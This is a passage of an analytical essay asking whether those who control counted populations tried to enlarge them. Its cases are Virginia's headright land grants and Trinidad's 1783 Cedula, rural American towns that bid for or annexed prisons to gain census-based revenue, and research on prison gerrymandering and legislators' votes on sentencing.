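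Planters also had more land than they could work. Randolph estimated that they cultivated about 40,000 of the 500,000 acres they had patented. His total was too low, since the rent that officials collected in the late 1680s corresponds to roughly 700,000 acres, but other officials agreed that large tracts lay idle. A planter with idle fields had good reason to buy a slave to work them, but little reason to buy one to get more land.

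Bruce (1896), in *System of Labor*, a chapter of an economic history of Virginia, attributed the growth of slavery there to "an irresistible economic law". Tobacco needed labour, he argued, and as planters put more land under the crop they would import far more Africans as soon as ships could supply them. The Library of Virginia's account likewise treats a change in land ownership as the main result of headrights. The system may have been meant to give small plots to many immigrants, but it left large tracts in the hands of a few merchants, shippers and speculators.

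When headrights for Africans ended, Virginia's slaveholders lost the reward but kept their slaves. American slavery never allowed the same test for House seats. Virginians imported many more Africans in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth. The test is imperfect because Parliament had opened the African trade to more English merchants in 1698, which made slaves easier to buy just as the land grants ended. Still, the continued imports show that planters did not need the grants to keep buying slaves.

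### Trinidad's Cedula of 1783

Trinidad was a thinly settled Spanish island off the coast of Venezuela. The Spanish king had granted it privileges in 1776 to encourage settlement and trade, and in November 1783 he issued a much fuller decree, the Cedula of Population. Caribbean History Archives' *The Royal Cedula of 1783 translated into English by Governor Chacon* (2013) reproduces its 28 articles. Foreigners could settle if they were Roman Catholics from friendly countries and swore allegiance to Spain. They received free land, and more for each slave they brought.

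| Settler | Land for the settler | Land for each slave |
|---|---|---|
| White | 32 acres | 16 acres |
| Free black or mixed-race | 16 acres | 8 acres |

A white couple who arrived with twenty slaves would therefore have received 384 acres, 320 of them for the slaves. The rules left less room for fraud than Virginia's. Officials entered each settler's name, date of admission and number of family members in a "vellum book of population", and the Crown took the land back if the settler gave up and left within the first five years.

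Trinidad's population grew very fast. Atlanta Black Star's *6 Facts About Slavery in Trinidad That Shaped the Society* (2014) reports that Port of Spain grew from under 3,000 people to 10,422 in five years. Those figures look too large for the town and probably describe the island, which had 18,627 inhabitants in 1797. About 10,000 of these were enslaved, 5,000 were free people of African or mixed descent, 2,500 were white and 1,082 were Amerindian. If the island started with fewer than 3,000 people, the number of slaves rose by at least 7,000 in fourteen years.

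The sixteen acres alone may not explain this growth, because the same decree gave settlers many other reasons to come. They could import slaves free of duty for ten years from 1785. Over the same period they paid no tithes and no sales tax on their produce, and they could trade directly with French ports. The government also promised to sell them cattle, flour and tools at cost. The only tax on slaves, one piece of eight a year for each, began ten years after a settler arrived. Atlanta Black Star credits the decree, which included all of these terms, with starting a steady stream of immigration.

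Planters on the French islands also had reasons to leave, and Spain was recruiting them. An archive record from the University of the West Indies, *Land granted by the Spanish Government* (2011), describes the Cedula as an effort to attract people from other islands, particularly the French ones. Martinique had suffered from ants for years, and the decree ordered officials to inspect goods from infested islands so that settlers would not bring in the insects. The poor market for Martinique's and Guadeloupe's sugar in the 1780s would have encouraged some planters to start again on fresh soil. The revolt of 1791 then crippled sugar production in Saint-Domingue, which raised the price for growers elsewhere.

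The Cedula granted land for slaves whom settlers imported "with them". On that wording, it rewarded a planter for moving an existing workforce to Trinidad, but not for buying people from a slave ship later. A planter who left Martinique with twenty slaves raised Trinidad's count and lowered Martinique's by the same number. The total enslaved population grew only if planters bought Africans to replace those who had left or to work the new estates, and the population figures cannot show how many did. The land grants probably influenced where owners took slaves more than how many people they enslaved.

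### The reward and the person who paid

A Virginian who imported ten Africans in 1650 could claim 500 acres in his own name and sell the claim without farming the land. A planter who bought ten Africans from a ship at Charleston in 1804 received no such claim, because any gain in House seats went to the whole state.

A headright should have been more likely than a House seat to make a private buyer acquire people for the sake of a count. Yet by the 1690s the easiest way to get land under the headright was to buy a false claim, and planters kept importing slaves after the reward ended. A House seat was a much weaker and slower reward, so it would be surprising if it had influenced buyers more.

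This argument applies only to private buyers. In Virginia and Trinidad the authorities gave away land to get people, because they wanted colonies that could produce crops and defend themselves. The Cedula required inhabitants to keep arms, both against invaders and to keep their slaves "in awe". Governments were willing to give up something of value for a larger population when they expected to benefit from it. A state legislature that valued seats might have been willing to do the same, but the land grants do not show whether any was. South Carolina's decision to keep its ports closed through the 1790s is better evidence on that question.

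## Rural towns that sought prisons

In the 1980s, small American towns gave land to state governments to attract prisons, much as the Spanish Crown had given away land in the 1780s to attract people to Trinidad. Each prison held hundreds or thousands of inmates whom the census would count as residents, so getting one raised a town's official population.

Counting prisoners as residents gave a prison's neighbours extra political representation and gave the town a larger share of any money that the state divided by population. Local officials discussed this money openly and put figures on it. If towns ever enlarged their counts on purpose, the evidence should be easiest to find in those discussions.

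### From fighting prisons to bidding for them

The sociologist John Eason (2010) writes in *Mapping prison proliferation* that around 1970 most towns protested when a state proposed an unwelcome project nearby, but that some rural towns later began lobbying for prisons. Marc Mauer of the Sentencing Project, an advocacy group, said in *Town need revitalizing?*, a 2000 article in The Christian Science Monitor, that officials would have resisted a prison twenty years earlier but "now they are begging".

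The number of people in state and federal prisons grew from 195,000 in 1970 to 1.2 million in 1998, largely because of tougher sentencing laws, and states needed somewhere to hold the additional prisoners. Rural areas were losing jobs over the same period. Prison Policy Initiative's *Building a Prison Economy in Rural America* attributes rural towns' interest in prisons to declines in farming, mining, timber and manufacturing, and to the chain stores that replaced local shops.

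Eason counts 486 prisons that opened in rural America between 1980 and 2006. Thirteen opened in 1980 and 37 in 1995, the peak year, but only four in 2005. On average, a new rural prison had 879 inmates and 286 staff. The towns that got prisons in the 1990s had about 5,500 people on average, so the inmates of a typical prison inside town limits would have raised the local count by about 16 percent.

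Many states asked towns to bid for prisons. According to Prison Legal News' *Prisoners of the Census*, towns offered donated land, better water and sewage systems, and subsidised housing for prison employees. In Illinois, 27 communities competed for one prison in 1999. States and private companies also promoted prisons. A spokesperson for California's prison department praised them as an industry without seasonal fluctuations or pollution, and companies offered guarantees against a fall in local house prices.

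Getting a prison could be expensive for a town. Gutierrez reports in *Mass Incarceration In Rural Communities* that Susanville, California, had to spend millions of dollars on roads, police and other services after a state prison opened there in the late 1990s. The town's unemployment rate was about 10 percent in 2016.

### What officials said they wanted

Most officials talked about jobs. Dustin Hull, the mayor of Buckeye, Arizona, expected the state prison there to eventually bring 2,000 jobs and hoped inmates' families would fill new hotels. Thomas Coughlin, who ran New York's prisons from 1979 to 1994, said in 1990 that people saw prisons as "the anchor for development in rural areas".

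Hull also brought up the count, telling The Christian Science Monitor that more guards would mean more inmates, "and the more funding we will get". The newspaper reported that Buckeye would receive $600 a year for each inmate because the census counted inmates like other residents. A local official was openly saying that he wanted a larger controlled population because it would be counted, although he wanted money rather than political weight.

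In Coxsackie, New York, 2,100 prisoners made up 27.5 percent of the town's population at the 1990 census. They had little or no income, so counting them lowered the town's average income and made the town look poorer to the federal housing department. Newsday (2000) reported that Coxsackie had won several grants from the department, of up to $600,000 each. Ron Roth, the town's planning director, said that the latest increase in prisoners would make the town "even more competitive". But Roth was describing what Coxsackie gained from prisons it already had, and did not say that the town had wanted them for the grants.

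Neither Hull nor Roth mentioned votes or districts in these interviews, which is weak evidence that political weight was not on their minds.

### Studies of where prisons went

Researchers have also tried to infer why towns got prisons from the kinds of places that got them. Eason compared the 1990 census characteristics of the sites of 176 new prisons from the 1990s with those of the rest of 13,155 rural places. Because only 1.3 percent of the places got a prison, he used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with a correction for rare events.

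| Average in 1990 | Towns that got a prison | Other rural towns |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5,484 | 4,092 |
| Below the poverty line | 23.3% | 18% |
| Unemployed | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Black | 15% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 3% |

Poorer towns and towns with larger Black or Hispanic populations were more likely to get a prison, after Eason accounted for the other factors and for differences between states. Unemployment made no clear difference. Having an older prison within ten miles multiplied the odds by about six, although Eason estimates that only about three-quarters of the data for this variable were accurate. He was mainly challenging the view that prisons went to poor white towns that supported themselves by holding Black prisoners.

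The result for poverty fits the idea that towns wanted jobs. It also fits the idea that states chose poor towns because land was cheap there or residents were less able to object. Eason's model cannot distinguish a town's wish for a prison from a state's choice of site, and he says he is studying where prisons went, not how states placed them.

Hoyman and Weinberg (2006), whose work Eason summarises, studied how North Carolina chose counties for 24 prisons between 1970 and 2000. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how a county's characteristics change its chance of getting a prison at any given time. They used poverty and unemployment as proxies for a county's motive to seek a prison, and homeownership and population density as proxies for likely opposition. Counties with more homeowners, more graduates and denser populations were less likely to get a prison. The size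 of the Black population was not an important predictor.

Neither study measured political credit. That would have required data on how much extra weight a prison gave nearby voters, and on whether the people who gained had any influence over the choice of site. Both models also left out the state money distributed by population. A poor town might have wanted that money as well as the jobs, so a finding that poor towns got prisons can't show that the count was irrelevant.

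Eason's state totals allow a crude test of whether shared revenue drew towns to prisons. Lotke and Wagner, in *Prisoners of the Census*, report that Texas transfers hardly any revenue between regions or levels of government, while Arizona transfers a lot. If this revenue had been the main attraction, Arizona towns should have been especially eager for prisons. But Texas opened 60 rural prisons between 1980 and 2006, more than any other state, and Arizona was not among the top ten. Texas is much larger and has many more prisoners, but its record suggests that towns would take prisons without a payment for each person counted.

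Eason later did fieldwork in Forrest City, Arkansas, which has a federal prison. In *Big House on the Prairie* (2017), he argues that local leaders saw a prison partly as a way to repair the town's reputation. A model built on census data could not have detected that motive or a wish for political weight.

The economic benefits often fell short of what towns had hoped. Hooks and colleagues (2004) examined counties nationwide from 1969 to 1994 and found that prisons held back growth in the counties already growing most slowly. Farrigan and Glasmeier (2007) compared prison towns with similar towns that had none and found only small gains. Eason objects that studies of growth can miss the benefit of a prison that merely slows a town's decline. But towns' motives depended on the benefits they expected, and most of these towns had bid before anyone published these results.

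### Annexing a prison in Arizona

Buckeye, Arizona, got its prison by annexing it. The state had put the Lewis prison about ten miles from the town, and in 1999 a new state law allowed towns to annex prisons. Buckeye and neighbouring Gila Bend both tried to annex Lewis, and Buckeye succeeded that December, a little over three months before census day. The town had 5,038 people before the annexation, and Lotke and Wagner put the prison's population at 4,600.

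The two towns were competing for shares of a fixed sum. Under the Arizona Legislature's *43-206. Urban revenue sharing fund; allocation; distribution; withholding*, cities and towns divide 18 percent of the state's net income tax from two years earlier (15 percent until 2023). Each one's share of the money equals its share of the total population of Arizona's cities and towns, including prisoners. Cities and towns also receive 27.5 percent of the state's fuel taxes and related fees, and the state allocates half of that by population, according to the City of Glendale's *State Shared Revenue*.

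Gila Bend had even more to gain in proportion to its size. The Arizona Department of Revenue's *Preliminary FY 2025/26 Expenditure Limitations* (2025) lists its 2024 population as 1,894. Adding 4,600 prisoners to a town that size would have more than tripled both its population and its share of the income tax.

Estimates of Buckeye's gain vary. The mayor promised $1.3 million a year, the Monitor reported $1.6 million, and Prison Legal News estimated a little over $10 million in a decade. All are below the roughly $2.5 million a year that 4,150 inmates would bring at the reported $600 each. The difference may be partly because the prison was less than a quarter full when the Monitor's reporter wrote, and the 2000 census could include only the inmates who were there that spring.

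Buckeye is the clearest case so far of a controller timing an increase to a census. Arizona's towns hurried to annex a prison because the 2000 count would affect their revenue for years, whereas slave imports had been lower before the first two censuses than after them. The towns could annex the prison cheaply because the state had already built it and was filling it, and annexing it did not increase the number of prisoners or move any of them.

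The contest could not have been about power in the state legislature, because Lewis stood on the same land whichever town annexed it, and state mapmakers would have found the same number of people there. Annexation could have changed political weight inside Buckeye, but the town wanted the prisoners counted for its revenue, not for its council districts. When it drew those districts after the 2000 census, it left the prisoners out, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Fixing prison-based gerrymandering after the 2010 Census* (2010). Otherwise the prison would have been a district by itself, with no voters.

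Florence, an older prison town southeast of Phoenix, depended on prisoners far more. In the early 2000s it had about 5,000 free residents and 12,000 prisoners. Lotke and Wagner cite an estimate that the prisoners brought in $4 million a year in state and federal money, while the free residents brought in $1.8 million and the town raised $2.3 million itself. The state and federal money came to about $330 per prisoner and $360 per free resident, roughly the equal amounts that Arizona's formula implies.

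When the state announced plans to close its prison in Florence, officials expected the town to lose about $400 per inmate. AZPM, a public broadcaster, reported that the total would be $1.3 million, or about a tenth of the town's annual budget. The loss was apparently larger, since the town's *Florence Forward* says the closure cut the population by about 3,000 and revenue by more than $3 million, though it does not say over what period. In 2026 the council was considering raising the local sales tax from 2 to 3.5 percent, partly because of the lost revenue.

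Florence also worked to get every prisoner into the count. The town challenged its 2020 census figure, and the correction added 786 inmates. The Copper Courier's *10,000 Residents Added to Arizona’s 2020 Census Count* reported that they could bring in nearly $500,000. The Census Bureau had missed people who were in Florence, so the town was not misreporting as Virginia's landowners had. But it had a financial incentive to get the inmates counted that was unrelated to representing them.

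According to the City of Goodyear, Arizona now divides income tax revenue among its municipalities using the Census Bureau's yearly population estimates. A prison that opens in the middle of a decade can therefore raise a town's revenue soon, but it normally doesn't affect political districts until after the next census.

### What one more prisoner was worth

Outside Arizona the sums were usually small. Lotke and Wagner examined town and state budgets, interviewed officials, and estimated that each prisoner brought a place between $50 and $250 a year, most often about $100. At the usual rate, a new 1,000-bed prison would have brought in about $100,000 a year, which they compare to the price of a fire truck.

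Prison Legal News linked prisoners to nearly $2 trillion in federal money over ten years, and argued that counting them at their home addresses would destroy one of the main economic incentives for seeking prisons. But the largest sources of public money, for schools, health and highways, tend not to depend on population in a way that would reward a prison town. Some smaller programmes do. The Appalachian Regional Commission, a federal agency that distributed about $60 million a year to poor communities, used population in its formula. A county with a prison therefore gained at the expense of similar rural counties without one. New York City, for example, lost nothing because it was not eligible for the money.

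Coldwater, Michigan, annexed three prisons in 1998, as Wagner (2011) recounts in *MI city de-annexes prison to reduce costs*. The state paid the city $29,000 for municipal services in 1999, or $12.68 for each of the 2,286 prisoners. In the autumn of 2000, voters passed a rule requiring 1.5 firefighters for every 1,000 people. With the prisoners in its population, Coldwater would have had to hire three more firefighters, at a cost of about $56,000 a year. The council detached the prisons that November.

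Coldwater's council wanted the prisoners in its population count while they brought in money and dropped them once they cost more than they brought in, though no prisoners moved either time. A larger count can raise costs for other towns too. Prison Policy Initiative's *Prison town says census count cost funds* reports that prison towns in Connecticut pay higher public health fees because of their inmates, and that Anamosa pays more to use the county dump.

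| Place | Yearly money per prisoner | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coldwater, 1999 | $13 | State revenue sharing |
| Typical prison town, early 2000s | About $100 | Various taxes and grants |
| Florence, early 2000s | About $330 | State and federal funds |
| Florence, before the closure | About $400 | State revenue sharing |

Even Arizona's payments were small next to a prison's payroll. At the average ratio in Eason's data, a prison with 1,000 inmates would employ about 325 people. If each earned just $25,000, the payroll would be $8.1 million a year. The same prison would bring in about $400,000 under Florence's formula and $100,000 in a typical town.

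The town government receives the shared revenue, however, while wages go to prison staff, many of whom live elsewhere. Gutierrez quotes a Colorado development official who said that a large share of the workers in Florence, another prison town, lived in bigger cities. A mayor could therefore care more about the shared revenue than these totals suggest, particularly if the prison already existed and the town only had to annex it. For a town deciding whether to bid for a new prison, the expected jobs were the larger benefit.

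The low estimates come from opponents of the current counting rule. Wagner runs the Prison Policy Initiative, which has long argued that the rule distorts political power and hardly affects funding. Rural towns would be easier to persuade if they believed they had little money to lose. But Coldwater's figures came from its own city manager, and Lotke and Wagner also report Arizona's much larger sums.

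### Towns that refused the political credit

Hundreds of local governments, mostly in small, rural and conservative places, have left prisoners out of their district maps. Kajstura (2024), in *A record number of city councils and county commissions tackled prison gerrymandering*, found another 21 that did so for the first time after the 2020 census, and thinks the list is incomplete. Some subtract the prisoners from the census figures before drawing districts. Others leave the prison outside every district, or add enough people to the prison's district to give it as many non-incarcerated residents as the others. A few split the prison between districts to spread its effect.

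These governments gave up population that the census had credited to them. In Greene County, New York, counting prisoners would have given Coxsackie almost another full seat in the county legislature, but the legislature removed them from the count. Iberville Parish, Louisiana, excluded its prisoners to avoid a school board district with only two eligible voters. In a 2011 statement to reporters, reprinted in its *Prison gerrymandering*, the Prison Policy Initiative said that, with one exception, counties had adjusted their figures whenever the public learned of the problem. The group has an interest in describing its cause as popular, but the long list of places that excluded prisoners makes the broad pattern hard to doubt.

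Most people in places with prisons had nothing to gain from counting prisoners toward local political weight, which helps explain why these places gave it up so readily, even if some towns had sought prisons to get it. Within a county, extra weight for the prison's neighbours reduces everyone else's. Greene County's legislators had to decide whether Coxsackie should have more power over the rest of the county, and most of them represented other towns. Their vote is therefore weaker evidence of Coxsackie's motives than of the other towns'.

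Places were more willing to count prisoners when doing so would disadvantage outsiders. Gardner, Massachusetts, excluded 892 prisoners from its city council districts because they would have had a district to themselves, but it still claimed them for state and congressional districts. Coxsackie kept using its prisoners to compete for federal grants after the county had stopped counting them toward seats. Prison Policy Initiative's *Local officials tell prisoners* reports that when the Census Bureau placed a prison in the wrong town, the town that had the prison often complained.

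Some local officials disliked the extra money that came from counting prisoners. Jerry Kilgore, a commissioner in Howard County, Texas, from 1995 to 2010, fought against counting the county's 5,000 prisoners as residents. He told Gutierrez that the count gave the county more road money than it needed and that he didn't "feel good about it". The county left the prisoners out when it drew its districts. Including them would have given four people in one precinct as much influence as ten elsewhere.

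A few places still count prisoners when drawing local districts. Kajstura lists eight cities and counties where prisoners make up more than half of at least one district. The highest share is 86 percent, in Lake County, Tennessee. Three of the eight are in Wisconsin, where the state's attorney general told local governments in a 1981 opinion not to exclude prisoners. Juneau County wanted to exclude them but could not. Tennessee has explicitly allowed counties to exclude prisoners since 2016, but most of those affected have not. Kajstura reports elsewhere that Mansfield, Ohio, discussed the prisoners in its fifth ward in 2002 and decided to keep its districts as they were. Prisoners now make up 66 percent of a district there.

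Mansfield and the Tennessee counties show that officials sometimes tolerate or even like the extra weight, but they don't show that officials sought prisons to get it.

### Immigration detention

Towns that host immigration detention centres can receive money for each detainee without waiting for a census. MuckRock's *The Private Prison Primer* reports that many get a flat fee or a commission for each inmate. HuffPost's *Private Prisons Profit From Immigration Crackdown, Federal And Local Law Enforcement Partnerships* reports that Pinal County, which contains Florence, received $2 a day for each person held in one private prison. That is $730 a year for each occupied bed, almost twice what Florence expected from the state for each inmate it counted. The county earned about $1.4 million from the agreement in one year.

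A daily fee is a much stronger reason to want full cells than a higher census count. The government that signed the agreement receives the fee, and its income rises as soon as another detainee arrives. If the centre is full in June and empty on census day, the town still earns the fee for June. Yet even direct payments may not be enough to make a government keep detainees. Pinal County also held immigration detainees, whom the census would have counted, in its own jail for a time. Fronteras Desk's *Pinal County Reaches Agreement Over Housing State Inmates* reports that the county stopped because the federal government did not cover all the costs.

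Immigration detention expanded again in 2025 and 2026. Under the usual-residence rule, the 2030 census would count detainees where the government held them. But most are noncitizens of the kind that the Trump administration has proposed to exclude from House apportionment. Under that proposal, detention centres might not help a state win a House seat, though any daily fee for holding detainees would be unaffected.

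### Whether the towns created more prisoners

A town that wins a prison gets inmates from elsewhere. Around 2000, Dallas County, Texas, had convicted 15.1 percent of the people in the state's prisons and held none of them, while Walker County had convicted 0.2 percent and held 10.4 percent. Competition between towns determined where prisoners were counted, but the courts and sentencing laws determined how many there were.

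When Arizona closed its prison in Florence, it paid the company CoreCivic to hold up to 2,706 of the displaced prisoners in Eloy, another town in Pinal County. Lyon's *Arizona Closing Prison, Moving Prisoners to CoreCivic Lockup* puts the contract at $420 million over five years. Florence's population count fell, and Eloy's could rise by the same number. Because both towns draw on the same state fund, most of the money Florence lost could go to Eloy.

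Building more cells did not guarantee more inmates. Hardin, Montana, approved $27 million in bonds for a detention centre that was finished in 2007. The town had no written commitment from the federal government, which never sent anyone. Arizona Prison Watch (2010) reports that the building stood empty for three years while the bonds went into default.

Empty beds give a prison's owner a reason to look for inmates. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Mississippi's Prison-Building Spree Creates Glut Of* (2001), Wackenhut Corrections, a private prison company, had 130 unused bunks in one of its Mississippi prisons. The company could not fill them by itself, so in March 2001 its president took two state senators, who could change the state's laws, to dinner and described the problem.

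## Legislators with prisons in their districts

State legislators, unlike towns that wanted prisons, can increase the number of prisoners. They write the sentencing laws, fund new cells and, in most states, draw their own districts. Legislators with a large prison in their district also benefit from the count more directly than slave buyers did, because their districts need fewer voters to reach the required population.

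Wagner (2002), writing in an Albany newsletter, argued that counting prisoners in the districts where they are held gives legislators "perverse incentives" to support harsh punishment. His example was New York, where a few senators with many prisoners in their districts also had great influence over the drug laws that had put many of those prisoners there.

### Seven districts in upstate New York

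New York passed the Rockefeller drug laws in 1973. As Staples (2004) explains in the New York Times article *Why Some Politicians Need Their Prisons to Stay Full*, they required judges to sentence many nonviolent first offenders to 15 years to life. The state's prison population was 5.6 times larger in 2000 than in 1970. About two-thirds of the prisoners came from New York City, but 91 percent were in prisons upstate, the mostly rural area north and west of the city.

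Courts generally accept a population gap of up to 10 percent between a state's largest and smallest legislative districts, or about 5 percent either side of the average. In *Importing Constituents*, Wagner (2002) subtracted prisoners from the district populations on the state Senate's new map. Seven upstate districts then fell more than 5 percent below the map's average of 306,072 people.

| Senator | Population on the map | Prisoners | Shortfall without prisoners |
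|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Stafford | 299,603 | 12,989 | 6.4% |
| Raymond Meier | 291,303 | 3,563 | 6.0% |
| James Wright | 290,925 | 5,291 | 6.7% |
| Nancy Hoffman | 291,303 | 2,881 | 5.8% |
| James Seward | 291,482 | 3,108 | 5.8% |
| Michael Nozzolio | 291,303 | 3,551 | 6.0% |
| Dale Volker | 294,256 | 8,951 | 6.8% |

These districts needed their prisoners only because the Senate's Republican majority had drawn the districts small. It had also put about 4 percent too many people into each district in Queens, a Democratic part of New York City. Mapmakers could have raised all seven upstate districts to the 5 percent limit by moving some boundaries to add a total of about 25,500 residents, or a twelfth of one district.

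Statewide, the count moved 43,740 people out of New York City, about a seventh of a Senate seat. The political effect could have been larger, because changing one district's boundary also changes its neighbours'. Wagner estimated that counting prisoners at home could gain urban Democrats two seats in each house (Tilove 2002, *Minority Prison Inmates Skew Local Populations as States Redistrict*).

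### Volker, Nozzolio and the drug laws

Dale Volker, a former police officer, chaired the New York Senate committee that handled criminal law, and Michael Nozzolio chaired the Senate's crime committee. *Census count helps postpone drug reform in New York* (Wagner 2004) reprints part of an August 2001 New York Times editorial that described both men as influential in blocking challenges to the drug laws. Volker called himself "the keeper of the keys" because he controlled the process for allocating new prisons, and he said legislators competed to get them. Senators and their aides denied that fear of losing prisoners affected their support for mandatory sentences.

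In June 2004 the two houses failed to agree on a reform. The Assembly, the lower house, wanted to shorten a broad range of drug sentences, while the Senate wanted to change only the most extreme ones. Nozzolio said the Senate's focus was "on the victim, not the drug dealer". That November some prominent Republicans struggled against opponents who campaigned on drug reform. The Senate then agreed to shorter sentences for possession, but still refused to let judges send some offenders to treatment instead of prison.

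Staples thinks full prisons were clearly good for these senators' districts but leaves open whether the senators had "consciously made the connection". He also names local prosecutors as a powerful force behind mandatory sentences. The senators' retreat after the election suggests they were more worried about the next election than the next census.

Volker's remarks to Tilove in 2002 became the best-known statement by any legislator with prisons in his district. He said it was a good thing that his prisoners could not vote, because "They would never vote for me." His home county had more cows than people, and he said he would sooner take his chances with the cows. The joke shows that he knew he did not answer to the prisoners. But he did not say that he wanted more of them or that he supported long sentences to keep their number up. He defended the count as fair because the prisons were in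 his district and he believed the census had missed many other upstate residents.

Peter Palumbo, a Rhode Island representative whose legislature was about to shrink by a quarter, said in 2001 that the prison in his district had caused him grief with constituents for years. "Now maybe it will help with redistricting," he said. Bev Kilmer, a Florida representative with 8,443 inmates in her district, told Tilove, "We worked hard to get these facilities." She explained that the local economy was slow and few businesses wanted to move there. Kilmer thought it fair to count the inmates, since her sprawling district would otherwise have had to grow, but she was also considering a bill to let counties leave prisoners out of their own districts.

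### Prison jobs and district population

A senator might defend long sentences to protect prison jobs or to keep up the district's population. Jobs are the more urgent concern. Prison Legal News' *Prison Town Legislators Represent Prisoners' Interests?* points out that fewer prisoners would not have changed Nozzolio's district until after the 2010 census, but would have hurt the local economy much sooner. The article's figure of more than 10,000 prison workers must be far too high for a district with 3,551 prisoners. At the average staffing ratio Eason found in new rural prisons, the district would have had about 1,150.

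In Nozzolio's district, 1,105 prisoners were serving time for drug offences. If all of them had gone home in the summer of 2004, he could still have run in four elections with the same district boundaries. Based on the 2002 figures, the next mapmakers would have needed to add about 570 residents to bring the district back to the 5 percent limit. But losing a prison could have turned its staff and their families against him before the next election. Staples writes that the corrections officers' union dominated politics in such districts, and Volker and Kilmer told Tilove that they paid more attention to prison workers than to letters from inmates.

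Voting for longer sentences was also an inefficient way for a senator to add people to one district, because the state could house the extra prisoners anywhere. Volker's new district held about an eighth of New York's prisoners. If the state had locked up another 1,000 people and distributed them the same way, his district would have gained about 125, or 0.04 percent of a district's population.

The Republican majority had more to gain as a group, since the seven districts together held 56 percent of the state's prisoners. But it could gain much more by redrawing boundaries. Making the seven districts smaller than average left out 92,329 residents, while prisoners took the place of another 40,334. The new map even reduced the share of the state's prisoners in Volker's and Nozzolio's districts, from more than 23 percent to about 17 percent. These two senators were evidently not trying to keep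 as many prisoners as they could, though the party may have wanted to spread prisoners over more seats.

Extra seats could also have kept prisons full without changing anyone's motives. Priceonomics, an online publication, argues that prisons probably delayed drug reform by a decade by keeping tough-on-crime Republicans in power. On this account, the senators supported long sentences out of conviction or for local jobs, and the count gave them more votes to defend those sentences. This is plausible, and it would mean that counting a controlled population can enlarge it even if no controller is trying to benefit from the count. But Priceonomics does not identify a vote on the drug laws that one or two seats would have changed.

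### Thorpe's study of votes on punishment

Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist at the University of Washington, tested whether legislators with prisons in their districts vote differently on punishment. Her study, *Perverse Politics* (2015), covers California, New York and Washington State from 2000 to 2010. She recorded the location, size and capacity of the state, federal and private prisons there, and compared these with legislators' votes on sentencing for nonviolent crimes. She used logistic regression, controlling for party, ideology and population density, to compare legislators from similar rural districts with and without prisons.

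Thorpe (2015) reports in *How rural prison economies impede bipartisan efforts to end mass incarceration* that rural legislators with prisons in their districts were more likely to oppose reform. The largest effect she describes is for Democrats in New York voting on drug laws in 2007 and 2008. She told Marema in an interview for *The Politics of Prisons* that the chance of a rural Democrat opposing reform was about 40 percent with no prisons in the district and about 90 percent with the most. The effect was also strong in California but weaker in Washington, which has few prisons.

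The statistical model predicts the jump from 40 to 90 percent between the two extremes, so a district with a single prison would show a smaller difference. Districts with prisons may also differ from other rural districts in ways that an ideology score does not capture. For example, their voters may have sought prisons because they already favoured harsh punishment. Thorpe acknowledges that separating the effect of prisons from that of rural conservatism is very difficult.

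Thorpe also found that Republicans tended to oppose reform whether or not they had prisons in their districts. Volker and Nozzolio were Republicans, so her results give little reason to think they would have voted differently if they had represented districts without prisons.

Thorpe suggests that legislators wanted both the jobs and the larger population count. Her data cannot show how much each mattered, because a district with more prison capacity usually has more of both. She found no link between prisons and votes among legislators from metropolitan areas, which points towards jobs, because a prisoner adds as much to the population of a city district as to that of a rural one. Thorpe attributes the difference to rural areas having fewer other industries and depending more on prison work. The contrast is not decisive, because a city legislator may also represent many prisoners' families,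 who would press for the opposite vote.

### Kelly's study of Senate maps

In *The Strategic Use of Prisons in Partisan Gerrymandering* (2012), the political scientist Jason Kelly looked for evidence that parties used prisoners when they drew districts. He compared the state Senate maps of 46 states before and after the 2000 census, concentrating on states where control of the mapmaking had passed from one party to the other.

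A party gains most by putting prisoners in districts it already wins easily. Suppose one of its safe districts borders a closely fought one. If the party redraws the boundary so that the safe district takes in a prison with 1,000 inmates, that district needs 1,000 fewer other residents. The party can then move 1,000 people from a supportive neighbourhood into the close district, where their votes may decide the result.

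Kelly's results fit this strategy. *Gerrymandering and prisons* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2012) reports that when a party took over the mapmaking, its safe districts gained an average of about 300 prisoners under Republicans and about 400 under Democrats. In an average state, the new majority moved about 5,000 prisoners in total. The Washington Times (2012) quotes Kelly as finding "overwhelming evidence" that mapmakers took blocs of nonvoters into account.

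Wagner told Priceonomics that he doubted so many politicians had done this knowingly. The Census Bureau did not then identify prisoners in time for redistricting, so mapmakers could easily have missed them. Republicans might also have put prisoners in their safe districts by accident, because most prisons and many of those districts are rural. That would not explain why safe Democratic districts gained even more prisoners when Democrats drew the maps. Some mapmakers probably knew where the prisons were, although the totals cannot show how many.

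Kelly measured how parties divided existing prisoners among districts. His study does not show that mapmakers increased the number of prisoners, even if they all drew districts deliberately. Dividing existing prisoners was much quicker and cheaper than adding 5,000 people through longer sentences. His results also weaken the case that individual legislators had an incentive to add prisoners. If a party puts its prisons in safe districts, most of the electoral benefit goes to its candidates in neighboring close districts, not to the legislators who represent the prisons.

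In 2012, a proposed map in Wyoming put two sitting state senators in the same district. Priceonomics reports that one of them suggested a boundary that took in the 500 inmates of the prison at Torrington and left out his own house. The legislature adopted the plan, which let him keep his seat. This is clear evidence that he valued the prisoners for their number, but he could use them by moving a boundary, without adding to the prison population.

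The evidence on party control also fits poorly with a simple partisan scheme to strengthen rural Republicans. *Punishment is Purple*, a working paper on where prisons were built during the boom, found that Democratic control of a state's legislature predicted more building, and Democrats had little reason to help rural Republicans. However, many rural legislators in the South were Democrats at the time, so the finding does not rule out a rural interest shared by both parties.

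### States that now count prisoners at home

When a state starts counting prisoners at their home addresses, legislators with prisons in their districts lose the extra population but keep the prison jobs. Federal funding does not change either, as Kajstura and Wessler note in *What the ten worst prison gerrymanders of the 2020 redistricting cycle* (2024). If these legislators supported long sentences to protect the count, their support should weaken after the reform.

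*Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation* (Herzig 2026) reports that by February 2026 sixteen states had rules to count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing state legislative districts.

| First census affected | States | How they changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Maryland, New York | Law |
| 2020 | California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Nevada, New Jersey, Virginia, Washington | Law |
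| 2020 | Montana, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island | Decision of the redistricting commission |
| 2030 | Illinois, Maine, Minnesota | Law |

New York first used its new count in the 2012 elections, and Maryland in the 2014 elections. The states in the 2020 group followed in 2022 or later. Some laws passed long before they took effect. *Captive Constituents* (Ho 2011) lists Delaware among the first three states to act, before New York's Senate vote in August 2010, but Delaware did not apply its law until after the 2020 census.

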